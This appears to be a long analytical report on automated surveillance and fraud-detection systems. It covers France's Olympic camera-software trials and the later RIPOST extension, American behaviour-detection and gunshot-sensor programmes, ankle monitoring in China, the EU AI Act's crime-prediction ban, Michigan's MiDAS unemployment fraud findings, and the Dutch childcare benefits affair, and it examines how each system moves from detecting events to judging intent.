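In most of these experiments, people judge a handful of clips in which something happens, whereas operators watch for hours while very little happens. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) tested the effect of rarity by asking people to find tools among other objects in images resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. That experiment was about detecting objects, and rarity may affect judgements of intent differently. After dozens of harmless alerts, an operator might become slower to suspect anyone, including the few people who warrant suspicion.

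The consequences of a mistake also differ. Someone who misjudges a clip in an online experiment loses nothing, while an operator may cause an innocent person's arrest or fail to prevent an attack. She may take more care, or she may report anything doubtful to protect herself. We can't predict which from the experiments, and it probably depends on which kind of mistake her employer punishes.

Laboratory studies also leave out local knowledge and the chance to ask questions. A guard may know that the man on the bench waits there every evening for his daughter. Viewers of a silent clip do not, so their errors are a poor guide to the guard's, though a better guide to those of an operator watching an unfamiliar station from a distant control room.

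Employers could measure judgement under real conditions by adding test cases to ordinary work. Airports already do this for detection by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners see. The same method would be harder to use for intent. An actor can carry a bag out of a shop without paying, but he will move as he imagines a thief does. An operator who learns to spot actors may not get better at spotting thieves.

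## Field evaluations of cameras and sensors

France's 2023 Olympics law limited camera software to reporting listed events and left every decision to people. France tested this approach in stations and streets, and an official committee studied the results. Some American programmes instead tried to detect intent directly, or allowed suspicion to extend beyond what a sensor had detected. Auditors have examined several of these programmes.

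### The French trial

The law covered large sporting, recreational and cultural events that faced a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. Police, fire services and the security departments of SNCF, the national railway, and RATP, which runs the Paris metro, could use the software on live video from the venues and the transport serving them. The Sénat's *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée* (2025), a review by the upper house of parliament, lists the eight events that a government decree allowed the software to detect: abandoned objects, weapons, movement against the normal flow of traffic, intrusion into a closed area, a person on the ground after a fall, crowd movements, overcrowding and the start of a fire.

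The software could not use facial recognition, and the prefect, who represents the state locally, had to approve each use, for up to a month. Operators used it 47 times at about 30 events, with some 800 cameras in about 70 places. The total cost was around €0.9 million. Wintics supplied the Paris police, SNCF and RATP, and Videtics supplied Cannes.

The law also required an evaluation, published as the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). The committee found the software broadly satisfactory at detecting intrusion, wrong-way movement and crowd density, uneven for abandoned objects and weapons, and very poor for fires and falls. Crowd movements triggered too few alerts to judge how well the software detected them.

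### Correct alerts that did not matter

The committee separates technical from operational false positives. An alert is a technical false positive if the software mistakes a puddle for a suitcase, and an operational one if it reports a maintenance worker who is allowed on the tracks. The committee accepts that an alert for a suitcase can count as correct even when the owner is just out of the camera's view, since an operator can check.

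The table shows how much the distinction mattered during the Olympic Games.

| Operator and event | Alerts | Event occurred as defined | Alerts that mattered to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNCF, unattended objects | 270 | 102 | 21 |
| RATP, unattended objects | 193 | 42 | 2 |
| RATP, intrusions | 1,546 | 1,222 | 11 |
| RATP, crowd density | 346 | 305 | 1 |

SNCF's software made 168 technical errors. In 94 of them it classified station furniture as an abandoned object, and reflections, puddles or patches of light triggered another 35. After staff set up the cameras, extra furniture was brought into the Gare du Nord for the Games and it rained heavily. Of the 102 objects that really were unattended, 81 were cleaning or maintenance items. Even without technical errors, the software would have sent 102 alerts, and only about a fifth would have been relevant.

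SNCF counted an object as relevant if it might conceal something, like a suitcase or an opaque bin bag, or if it was dangerous in itself, like a gas cylinder. It excluded objects such as buckets and brooms because staff could see what was in them or that they could hold nothing. Because this rule depends only on what an object looks like, a designer could build it into the definition of the event and remove many operational false positives without using software to judge intent. However, the system would then miss anything hidden inside a cleaning machine.

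RATP's intrusion alerts were much more accurate. About 79% were correct, but staff passed on only 11 of the 1,222 correct ones to the security control room. RATP attributes this to the large number of staff on duty during the Games, who were often already dealing with whatever the camera had seen. One incident could also produce several alerts, since the software could report the same zone again after 30 seconds. The number passed on therefore measures how often an alert was useful to the control room and does not show how many intruders were dangerous.

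The Paris police used a different measure, which was whether a detection prompted the control room to act in some way. During the Paralympics they recorded 431 detections, mostly of dense crowds, and judged that 55 met this standard. They kept no statistics during the Olympics because, they said, officers were not yet familiar enough with the software. Each organisation decided for itself what counted as useful, so nobody can fairly rank their results.

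### Alarms at the Cannes film festival

Cannes had one municipal police officer per shift to handle alarms during its film festival in May 2024. The software raised 37,194 alarms, an average of about one every 28 seconds over the festival's 12 full days. Officers handled 25,639 of them, none of which required anyone to go to the scene. The other 11,555 went unhandled.

The people the software detected entering closed areas were all security guards from the festival building. Its weapon detector reacted to outstretched arms and to people scratching their noses, but missed some guns that police officers were carrying. Officers were supposed to judge every alarm, but they had 28 seconds for each, enough for little more than a glance at the picture, and they never looked at almost a third of the alarms.

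Results had improved by the time of the town's Christmas market. Videtics and the police chose lower cameras, spent longer adjusting the settings and raised the threshold for an alarm. The software then detected the rifles of soldiers on patrol. Officers also went to the funfair after a weapon alert and found a blunt sword that somebody had won as a prize. The Comité d'évaluation counts this as the only alert in the Cannes trials that led to a check on the spot.

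### What the software missed

Higher thresholds can make the system miss real events, and the trial rarely measured how many. To count missed events, somebody has to watch all the video and compare it with the alerts. The committee repeatedly asked for this on at least a sample of the video, but only some operators did it, and only occasionally. The committee also wanted staff to stage events by leaving a bag or entering a closed area.

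On one visit to Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing venue east of Paris, committee members saw that the software had detected two police patrols on a large uninhabited island. They asked whether other patrols had gone there undetected, and police later confirmed there had been only two. This was encouraging, but detecting two patrols in daylight on an empty island is an easy test. The software did worse at night, in dense crowds, and when cameras were far from the crowd.

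Some operators deliberately avoided alerts by setting high thresholds. RATP set the speed for a "crowd movement" so high that it received no such alerts during the Games, and Cannes set a high density limit for its festival and received no overcrowding alerts.

### A fall, or someone lying down

The decree specified a person on the ground *after a fall*, so detecting someone on the ground was not enough. According to the Comité d'évaluation, the difficulty is distinguishing people who have fallen from those who lie down deliberately. A person asleep on the pavement can look identical to one who is unconscious. Earlier footage might help the software distinguish them if a camera recorded how each got there, although a protester can drop to the ground as suddenly as someone who faints.

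Officials could have chosen a simpler definition, such as a person lying still for two minutes. This would include sunbathers and rough sleepers, but it would probably work well enough for sending help, since a guard can ask whether the person is all right. If the alert led to a fine, asking would not make up for a poor definition.

The software failed before this problem arose. In Paris it confused people with any object of similar size, and the police dropped the category before live use. In Cannes it mistook the pavement for a person on the ground. The trial is therefore good evidence that these two products could not detect people lying down, but it provides little evidence about whether better software could tell if someone had fallen or chosen to lie down.

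The committee was more worried about the opposite mistake, in which the software sometimes classified people who were sitting or standing still, particularly homeless people, as abandoned objects. An operator can correct such an error at a glance, but repeated alerts would keep drawing the attention of security staff to people who have done nothing except stay in one place.

### Whether to show operators the cause of an alert

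Both products reported the type of event detected to operators but did not mark it on the image. Staff could see the software's markings only while setting up the cameras. The committee thought that showing these markings during live use could help operators find the event and understand mistakes.

RATP would have liked the feature, but SNCF did not ask for it because it preferred staff to examine the picture without the software influencing them. The Cannes police also stressed that officers should search actively to keep human control effective. In a packed station, an operator who cannot find the object may lose time in which she could have helped. But a red box around one traveller may stop her from looking at anyone else, and laboratory research on automation bias gives some support to SNCF's concern.

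A designer could show the operator the unmarked image first and reveal the marking when she asks for it or records her own view. The trial did not test this or compare marked with unmarked images, so the disagreement is based on the operators' preferences.

### What staff did with the alerts

Very few alerts led to an intervention. The Paris police made one, for an intrusion at Vaires-sur-Marne. SNCF made seven, mostly for intrusions. Three of the seven came before the Games. One alert for an abandoned object at the Gare du Nord led to a security cordon and the use of a dog team. RATP passed 62 cases to its security control room over the whole trial, and a few led to interventions.

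One SNCF alert led to a formal report against a person who had entered a closed railway tunnel. The operator checked the live picture, saw the offence and sent a security team. The report names the operator but leaves out the software because, according to the committee, a person made the detection. This respects the legal requirement that the software not be the basis for a prosecution. However, later readers of the report, including the defendant's lawyer, would not learn why the operator was looking at that camera at that moment.

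The committee called the software's operational value "limited but real". The numbers were low partly because of the exceptional police presence, since an officer who can already see a crowd forming does not need a camera to detect it. The software seemed most useful in large, unpatrolled areas that someone could reach quickly. SNCF did not use it in stations where no guard could arrive in time.

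The results are mildly encouraging about separating detection from judgements of motive. Operators dismissed thousands of correct alerts, so they were evidently not treating each one as proof of wrongdoing. However, they knew they were in a trial, and the constant false alarms must have made it easy to be sceptical. Nobody checked whether they were right about the people in the alerts they dismissed. The Sénat concluded in February 2025 that the results were too limited to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and recommended a longer trial.

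### How the law has changed since the Games

The original trial ended on 31 March 2025. A law of 20 March 2026 on the 2030 Winter Olympics revived it until 31 December 2027, according to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house. Within months the government proposed extending it again in a public order bill known as RIPOST.

The government's wording in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement N°907* (2026) keeps the two purposes, preventing terrorism and preventing serious harm to people, and still restricts the software to "predetermined events". But it moves the end date to 31 December 2030 and allows the software in public buildings and other public places that face these risks, permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. The interior minister chooses the places.

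A list of events can easily become vaguer when it is described, as happened in the deputies' debate on 10 July 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu intégral*, 2026). Laurent Nuñez, the interior minister, said the software detected abnormal movements or an abnormal presence. When Andrée Taurinya, an opposition deputy, asked what was abnormal, he answered that a human operator would check and that a decree defined the events. His examples included unsuitable speed and damage to street furniture, neither of which was among the eight events in the 2023 decree.

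In his best example, the software could alert an operator if a lorry stopped on the quiet stretch of road beside the Louvre that burglars had used in the museum's famous robbery. The alert "A lorry has stopped here" describes an event without accusing anyone, and an operator could check every alert if few lorries stop there. But preventing jewel theft is not obviously one of the law's two purposes, so the example also shows how the software's use could expand beyond them.

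Supporters of the extension could reasonably argue from the evaluation that the Games were a poor test because they were so heavily policed, and that the software might prove more useful in ordinary places. Roger Vicot, a Socialist deputy, drew a different conclusion from the same evidence and proposed limiting the software to the three events it had detected well. Deputies rejected his proposal and approved the government's text by 42 votes to 23.

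The Sénat adopted the final version on 21 July. Permission lasts up to a month for an event and up to three months for a place with an exceptional risk, and both can be renewed. For a place with a permanent risk, it lasts as long as the permission for the cameras themselves. On 14 August the constitutional court upheld most of the law, and La Gazette France's *Sécurité du quotidien* does not list camera software among the provisions the court struck down. Boursorama's *Loi Ripost* reports that the law was published on 19 August.

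In *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group that opposes the software, identifies the extension as Article 50 of the new law and warns that repeated renewals could make the surveillance almost permanent. Renewals every three months are not even necessary for places with a permanent risk. Başhoruz's *France : le Conseil constitutionnel valide l'essentiel du projet de loi RIPOST* (2026) reports that the transport minister named the Gare du Nord, airports and Marseille's main station as possible sites, and spoke of detecting "abnormal situations".

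### Software that looks for shop theft

Deputies also tried to extend the approach to shops. The Assemblée nationale adopted a separate bill that would let software detect predetermined events likely to "present or reveal the risk of theft". Paul Midy, its sponsor, proposed similar wording for the RIPOST bill and described the targets as potential gestures of theft. Deputies approved his amendment by 38 votes to 25, but a joint committee of the two houses dropped it from the final law. The separate bill had not become law when La Quadrature du Net reviewed the outcome in September 2026. The group notes that shops still widely use such software, even though the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and CNIL, the data protection authority, have found it unlawful.

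An amendment in the Assemblée nationale copied the Olympics law's safeguards into the shop bill, so the same separation between detecting events and judging motives would formally apply.

The events themselves are harder to define without implying intent. A dense crowd or a fire can occur without anyone intending it, so an alert about either doesn't imply wrongdoing. Theft requires intent, so events chosen because they reveal a risk of theft are signs of that intent. Their definitions could still describe only the action, such as "a customer put an item in her own bag" instead of "a customer concealed an item".

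Even an alert that reported only the event would single out a customer when no theft may have taken place. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten of 1,000 customers mean to steal, and eight of them put an item in their own bag. If 50 of the other 990 do the same but intend to pay at the till, the software will correctly report 58 events, of which eight involve thieves. A guard who treated every alert as a theft would wrongly confront about six people for every thief he caught. Waiting to see whether the customer leaves without paying would rule out most of the innocent customers, but would give the guard much less time to act.

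Midy told deputies that the software reduces theft by 20% to 50% and costs shopkeepers about €20 a month. Another deputy said the theft figure was untrue, and neither gave a source in the debate. Even a large fall in theft would not show how often the alerts were right, because thieves may avoid a shop that advertises the software even if its alerts are often wrong.

### Behaviour detection at American airports

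The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) looked for intent directly through a programme called SPOT. Officers watched passengers for signs of stress, fear and deception, gave points for each sign and sent high scorers for questioning and extra screening. SPOT used no camera software, but it is a useful comparison because trained people judged passengers face to face and could ask them questions.

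The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in November 2013 that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had spent about $900 million on its behaviour detection programme since 2007. GAO reviewed research that combined more than 400 studies of deception and found that people who rely on behavioural signs detect lies about as well as chance, or slightly better. The number of passengers officers referred for extra screening varied by airport, from 0 to 26 per 160 hours of work. Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said some of the signs were subjective.

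The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, defended the programme with a 2011 study in which SPOT identified high-risk passengers more often than random selection did. GAO found serious flaws in the study. For example, officers knew which passengers had been chosen at random, which could have affected how they screened them. Terrorists were also far too rare for the study to measure how well officers detected them, so it relied on substitutes such as arrests and forged documents. Finding a nervous passenger with a forged passport does not show that officers can recognise someone who plans to attack an aircraft, though that passenger may well be worth stopping. GAO recommended limiting the programme's funding until TSA had better evidence, and the department disagreed.

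TSA later shortened its list to 36 behavioural signs. In July 2017 GAO checked all 178 sources that TSA had cited for these signs and found that 175 did not provide valid evidence. Many of the sources were news articles and opinion pieces. TSA had no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 signs.

These reviews weaken the idea that judgements of intent become reliable once a person makes them, although a lack of valid evidence does not prove that every sign was useless. The TSA officers could talk to passengers, which is the main advantage people have over software. But they had little chance to learn from their mistakes, because a harmless passenger and an undetected attacker who had postponed his plan would both have walked to their gates.

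### Gunshot sensors in Chicago

A gunshot sensor is much closer to a pure event detector. Chicago's ShotSpotter system used microphones to pick up loud bangs and estimate where they came from. Software classified the sounds, and company employees listened to possible gunshots before alerting the police.

Chicago's Office of Inspector General reviewed the results from the city's gunshot sensors in August 2021. Between January 2020 and May 2021, the police received 50,176 alerts for probable gunshots. Officers recorded evidence of a gun-related crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1%. Critics took this to mean that most alerts were wrong, while the sensor company said the review did not show its sensors to be inaccurate.

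The figure cannot settle that dispute, because an officer who finds nothing may have answered a false alarm, or the person who fired may have left and taken the cartridge cases. Records for 8,346 of the alerts also had no stated outcome. To measure technical false positives, the city would have needed an independent way of knowing when guns had been fired. The review does show that responding officers seldom recorded evidence of a gun crime, whatever the sensors had detected.

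More importantly here, it found that in some reports of street stops, officers cited the frequency of gunshot alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or searching someone, even when they were not responding to a particular alert. An alert that a gun was fired at a corner at 9:14 gives no information about a man who is there the next afternoon. If alerts are common, any given person nearby may be slightly more likely to have a gun, but that is equally true of everyone in the street, so it gives an officer no reason to stop one person rather than another.

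The alerts also partly reflected where the city had put its sensors, since a district without microphones would have had no alerts however many guns people fired there. The software reported events and made no judgements about intent, but it still changed how officers saw neighbourhoods. Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in September 2024.

### The crisp packet in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Camera software made by Omnilert classified his crisp packet as a possible gun. About 20 minutes later, police officers arrived with their weapons drawn, ordered him to his knees, handcuffed him and searched him, but found no weapon.

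People had reviewed the alert before the police came. Omnilert says its staff looked at the image and forwarded it to the school system. According to the principal's letter to families, the school system's security department then reviewed the alert, found no weapon and cancelled it. The principal, who had not realised the alert had been cancelled, reported the matter to the police officer assigned to the school, and he called the local police station for support.

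Human reviewers looked at the picture and correctly withdrew the report of a possible weapon, but the report still reached the police without notice of the cancellation, and officers responded to it. Omnilert said that the process had "functioned as intended". At most, this is true of the part that ended with the security department.

The software reported a gun that wasn't there, a technical false positive that did not involve judging intent. But to officers on their way to a school, a report of a person with a gun suggests an imminent attack, so the error quickly affected what they believed about the boy's intentions. A better procedure would keep the image, the last reviewer's name and the word "cancelled" attached to the alert whenever someone passed it on. It could also require the principal to confirm the alert's status before calling the police. Neither change would require a better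 detector, though one that recognised crisp packets would also have prevented this incident.

### How officials interpret ankle monitors

Most alerts do not lead to an armed police response. *Reading the Same Data Differently* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines slower judgements, using interviews from China's community corrections system, which supervises offenders outside prison. The interviewees were 26 people under electronic monitoring, most of whom wore GPS ankle monitors, and 12 officials who reviewed the data or decided how to respond.

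When an alert showed that a person had crossed a boundary, he might have left deliberately, but a GPS error or an imprecise boundary could also have caused the alert. A signal could be lost because of tampering, a faulty device or an underground garage. Officials considered how far the person had apparently gone and for how long, whether he seemed to be on his way home, and whether the area had known signal problems. They often watched first, then telephoned the person or asked for evidence, and took stronger action only when problems accumulated.

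Location monitoring is a fairly good example of separating event detection from judgements of motive. The monitor reports a position, and an official who knows the area can ask for an explanation. But officials also drew conclusions about character. They might ignore one late return but treat repeated small delays as a sign of the person's attitude or risk, even though a bus that is late every evening would produce the same record.

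People under supervision usually saw the rules, records and penalties but not this reasoning, so many thought the system was automatic and unforgiving even when officials were making allowances. Some stood near a boundary to find out how much their recorded position moved, or returned a little later than usual to see whether anyone reacted. Others stayed well away from boundaries and gave up ordinary activities. An official who saw only location records of someone repeatedly approaching a boundary could easily mistake caution for a plan to escape.

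Meng and colleagues distinguish between *sensing accuracy* (whether the record is right) and *interpretive accuracy* (whether people draw the right conclusion from it). They recommend showing the uncertainty in each location, letting people add explanations before officials decide, and recording why an official ignored, checked or acted on an alert. Recording such reasons would have been useful in France, where the number of dismissed alerts is known but the reasons for dismissing them are mostly unknown.

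The study relies on interviewees' memories. It did not compare officials' conclusions with what the supervised people had done, so it describes how officials interpret alerts but does not measure how often those interpretations are right. China's legal system also affects how freely people can challenge a record, and the pattern may differ elsewhere.

### Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes a related distinction for predictions about crime. Article 5(1)(d), which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence if the assessment is based *solely* on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things about someone, such as their behaviour, finances or movements. The ban also covers selling such a system or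 putting it into service for this purpose.

The article makes an exception for AI that supports a human assessment of whether a person is involved in criminal activity, provided the assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. For example, if a warehouse has lost goods and a recording shows a van leaving at 3 a.m. with no delivery booked, an investigator who suspects the driver could use software to compare the van's journeys with earlier thefts. However, the police could not use software to pick out the same driver as a likely thief merely because of his age, debts and previous addresses.

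The software may help only after there are facts about a suspected crime and a person has assessed them. This is stricter than asking an official to approve a machine's prediction, because an approval adds no new fact. Under the Act's explanatory recital 42, people should always be judged on their "actual behaviour".

The article only partly adopts the division between events and motives. Where the exception applies, the software may help to assess a person's involvement in a crime, which can include evidence of his intent. The ban also does not cover most systems that simply report events. An alert that someone has entered a railway tunnel, for example, is not a prediction about that person. The ban generally does not cover forecasts about places either, so the article would probably not have prevented officers from treating a street with many gunshot alerts as suspicious.

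If shop software flags a customer for putting an item in her bag, it relies on observed behaviour, so its assessment is probably not based solely on profiling. The case is harder if the software also raises her score because of her age or her visits to other shops. A court would then have to decide whether one ordinary gesture is enough to mean that the assessment is not based "solely" on profiling. If the court read that word narrowly, a developer could avoid the ban by adding almost any observed fact to a profile, including one that most innocent customers share.

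## Benefit systems that recorded fraud or intent from data mismatches

Benefit agencies look for mismatches between records instead of watching video. A mismatch is an event that anyone with both records can check. Official documents from Michigan and the Netherlands describe how two agencies went from finding mismatches to recording findings about claimants' intent.

### From a mismatch to a penalty in Michigan

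People who claim unemployment benefits in Michigan report any earnings to the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency every two weeks. Under state law, an overpayment counts as fraud only if an intentional and material misrepresentation or omission caused it. To find fraud, the agency therefore has to establish both that it paid too much and that the claimant meant to mislead it. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, for both tasks.

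Theresa Martin collected benefits in 2013 while working part-time. Northern Express' *Unemployed and Under Attack* (2016) reports that her employer paid her every two weeks, so she reported half of each payment as her weekly income. The employer reported what she actually earned each week. As a hypothetical example, if she earned $150 one week and $250 the next, she would have reported $200 for each, and the records would disagree in both weeks even though her total was right. Someone hiding earnings would be more likely to report too little overall.

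The software found the mismatch and recorded fraud, and no person reviewed the finding. Martin had received about $2,000 in benefits, but the agency demanded almost $9,000. She was frightened and paid some of it, and the state took her tax refund. A year and a half after the bill arrived, an administrative law judge heard the case against her and dismissed it almost immediately. She then had to call the agency repeatedly to get $5,200 back.

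The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the usual steps in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a lawsuit by other claimants.

| Step | Who or what carried it out |
|---|---|
| Compare the claim with the employer's wage report and flag a mismatch | Software, though staff could also open a case after an employer objected |
| Send the claimant a questionnaire about fraud | Software only |
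| Record the answers, or the lack of any after 10 or 14 days | Software or staff |
| Decide whether the claimant acted intentionally | Software, usually at night, or staff following the same fixed rules |
| Send the finding, then a bill for the overpayment and a penalty | Software |
| Take tax refunds, then part of the claimant's wages | Software requested the refunds, and the agency took the wages |

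If a claimant did not reply in time, the rules produced a finding of intentional misrepresentation. But the agency notified many people through a generic email that did not mention fraud, or wrote to addresses that had already returned its letters. It could also examine claims up to six years old, and people who had long since found work had little reason to check their benefit accounts. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of dishonest claimants and 50% of honest ones failed to reply. Silence would have a likelihood ratio of 1.2. If one in ten flagged claimants had meant to deceive the agency, a claimant's silence would raise the probability of intent to deceive from 10% to about 12%.

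Replying could also lead to a finding of fraud. The questionnaire asked claimants whether they had intentionally given false information, and then why they thought they were entitled to benefits. If a claimant chose "I needed the money", the rules produced a finding of fraud even if she had denied giving false information on purpose. Most honest claimants also claim because they need money. The rules also produced a finding of fraud if she chose either of two answers stating that someone else had filed or reported for her.

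In one notice, the agency explained why it thought it had overpaid. In a second, it told the claimant, "Your actions indicate you intentionally misled and/or concealed information", but did not explain how it had reached that conclusion. The agency billed Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff in the lawsuit, $7,095 for overpaid benefits and $28,380 as a penalty. The penalty, 80% of the total, depended on the finding of intent. Cahoo alleged that she had not known about the questionnaire, though records show that someone checked her online account 22 times between its arrival and the fraud finding.

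### Mismatches that the agency created

Some of the mismatches were false. Employers reported wages by quarter, and the agency asked them for a weekly breakdown. If an employer did not provide one, the software divided the quarter's wages equally among its 13 weeks. If a man earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost his job, and claimed benefits for the other seven, the software would credit him with $500 in every week. He would then appear to have hidden $3,500 in wages while claiming benefits.

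One plaintiff, Khadija Cole, received a notice that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. The U.S. District Court accepted that averaging earnings could be a reasonable way to start investigating an overpayment, but it considered a fraud finding based only on averaging to be neither fair nor impartial. Martin had also divided her pay evenly, over two weeks instead of 13, and the agency treated the result as fraud.

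### What the 93% error rate measures

Counts of the accused differ by source. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports 53,633 cases that the system flagged as fraud. A state spreadsheet produced in the lawsuit lists 67,740 people whose fraud cases involved MiDAS in some way. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's final count, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), is 49,910 people, some with more than one case.

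The well-known 93% is the share of findings that the agency overturned in its first review. That review covered 22,427 findings that the software had made without staff, of which the agency overturned 20,965 and upheld 1,462 (Associated Press, 2017). WDET's *Levin* (2016) reports a similar figure, that more than 90% of findings were wrong, but this comes from the state auditor and covers only cases in which the claimant had appealed.

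The agency later reviewed all the findings from the period that nobody had appealed.

| Findings reviewed | Number | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the software, first review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Made by the software, full review | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by the software, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

SBAM, a small business association in Michigan, gives the total overturned in the full review as 43,928, or about 70% of the cases.

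These percentages do not measure how many of the accused were innocent, because staff in the full review overturned every finding that rested on a claimant's failure to reply. Some of those claimants may have committed fraud, but the agency had no good evidence of it. The percentages also do not measure how often the records really disagreed. The agency concluded that most of the overturned cases involved overpayments but no intent to commit fraud. That conclusion comes from the agency whose conduct was in question, though it fits Martin's story and is plausible for a system with complicated reporting rules.

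### What staff involvement changed

Findings involving an investigator were overturned about half as often as those the software made alone, though more than four in ten of the findings involving an investigator were still overturned. The difference is some evidence that human review helped, but the agency did not refer cases to investigators at random, so the referred cases may have been stronger to begin with.

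The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim figures showing that, by May 2017, the agency had reviewed 14,454 cases with staff involvement and overturned 6,872. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding relied on wages averaged over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. In these cases, the agency had not established that the claimant worked in the weeks in question, so the error came before any judgement of intent. Reviewers overturned such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many employers were slow to do.

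Another 15% of the reversals followed new information from claimants the agency had managed to contact. In 7.5%, the information had reached the agency after the original decision and was already on file. In 5%, there had been no overpayment. Talking to claimants corrected some findings, but better wage records would have prevented many more in this group of cases.

Staff also had little freedom to judge intent, since they could apply the same rules as the software. A contractor had recommended automation partly to "reverse the Agency culture" in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the penalties too harsh. There was reason to want change, since state auditors had earlier found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's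 Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). But staff reluctance was one of the few things that might have stopped an unsupported accusation.

Sometimes it is hard to tell whether a person or the software made a finding. Hyon Pak answered three questionnaires in 2012 and ignored two more, apparently because he took them for duplicates. In December 2014 an employee typed his old answers into MiDAS and opened fraud cases. About four hours later, the software moved the cases from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed". One employee testified that she saw no sign of automated decisions in his case, and another swore that she had decided it herself. The agency eventually reversed the findings.

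The agency estimated for the courts that about 14.8% of its fraud findings might have been automated, but in its August 2017 figures, the software had resolved 40,195 of 62,784 cases, or 64%. The two figures must use different definitions of an automated decision, so the line between "software alone" and "with an investigator" is less clear than it appears in the table.

### *Bauserman* and the $20 million settlement

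Grant Bauserman, a former recipient of unemployment benefits, received a bill for $19,910 in December 2014. He protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. That September it declared its findings "null and void" and returned the money. He had been entitled to the benefits and had hidden nothing, so the agency was wrong about both the overpayment and his intent.

Bauserman and other claimants sued the state for taking their property without due process. The Michigan Supreme Court held, four to three, in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people can seek money from the state for such a violation if no other adequate remedy exists. Two of the three dissenters thought only the legislature could create that right. The third, Justice Clement, would have kept the test lower courts already used for such claims and denied these claimants damages under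 it. The majority did not decide whether the agency had violated the constitution, because the claimants had not yet had to prove their allegations.

Three months later, the state announced a $20 million settlement (Michigan Attorney General, *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*, 2022). A court approved it in January 2024, and about 3,000 people were eligible, according to Carr. The group was small because an earlier ruling had limited the case to people from whom the state first collected money on or after 9 March 2015. The agency had separately promised more than $20.8 million in refunds after its own review.

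Claimants had less success in the federal lawsuit. The district judge saw strong evidence that the built-in procedures were unfair, but refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone affected because different faults had harmed different people. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a federal appeals court granted two agency supervisors immunity. It reasoned that the remaining plaintiffs had received notices and could have appealed before losing any money, and that no earlier case had clearly made such treatment unlawful.

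### The Dutch label for intent or gross negligence

The Dutch tax authority pays benefits for childcare, rent and health insurance, and reclaims money when it decides it has paid too much. During the childcare benefits affair, it wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, partly by marking their debts *opzet/grove schuld* ("intent or gross negligence").

*Onderzoeksrapport Grensbedragen O/GS en MSNP* (2021), by the central government's audit service, Auditdienst Rijk, gives the definitions of intent and gross negligence. Intent meant acting knowingly and willingly, which included knowingly accepting a considerable chance of breaking the rules. Gross negligence covered serious carelessness by someone who should have understood that it could lead to an excessive payment. The label therefore did not require fraud. It also applied to both a deliberate lie and a badly neglected form,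 so an official who later saw it could not tell which had occurred.

The authority considered the label when someone asked for a personal payment plan. Under such a plan, people paid what they could afford for two years, after which the authority stopped actively collecting the rest. People with the label could get only a standard plan, which required full repayment within 24 months. For example, a mother who owed €12,000 and could spare €100 a month would pay €2,400 under a personal plan. Any later refunds or benefit arrears would go towards the debt for another three years. Under the standard plan, she would have to pay €500 a month.

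### How money thresholds replaced judgement

Managers used the size of a debt to decide which requests officials should examine. People whose debt was below a threshold normally got a personal repayment plan, while an official was supposed to assess whether those with larger debts were to blame. The table gives the main thresholds for childcare benefit.

| Period | Threshold | Above the threshold |
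|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 4 February 2016 | €1,500 per debt | An official assessed the case |
| 5 to 9 February 2016 | €5,000 a year, or €20,000 in total | An official assessed the case |
| 10 to 22 February 2016 | €3,000 a year | The parent got the label without an assessment |
| 23 February 2016 to 7 November 2019 | €10,000 a year | An official assessed the case |

A parent with a single debt of €4,000 would have faced an assessment on 4 February 2016, qualified for a personal plan on 8 February, received the label automatically on 12 February, and qualified for a plan again on 1 March. The parent's conduct and state of mind would have been the same throughout. Even if the threshold had been stable, exceeding it would have been poor evidence of intent, because a family with three children in full-time care can owe more after an honest mistake than a family with one child in care for two days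 a week owes after a dishonest claim.

In February 2016, managers of the national collection centre decided to presume blame for debts above €3,000 and send a letter without further investigation. For other benefits, the presumption applied to total debts of €5,000 or more. Auditdienst Rijk found that these thresholds were meant to keep the workload manageable. About 990 people were labelled as to blame during those days, and for about 920 of them (93%) the only explanation on file was a reference to the managers' decision. Nobody had assessed those 920 cases, and some of the people may have deserved the label.

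Officials made this decision and recorded it in the minutes of a meeting. The authority had a self-learning model that selected benefit applications for checks, but the auditors looked at 50 letters that followed such selections and found none that led to stricter treatment of a payment plan request. The sample was not designed to measure how often such treatment occurred.

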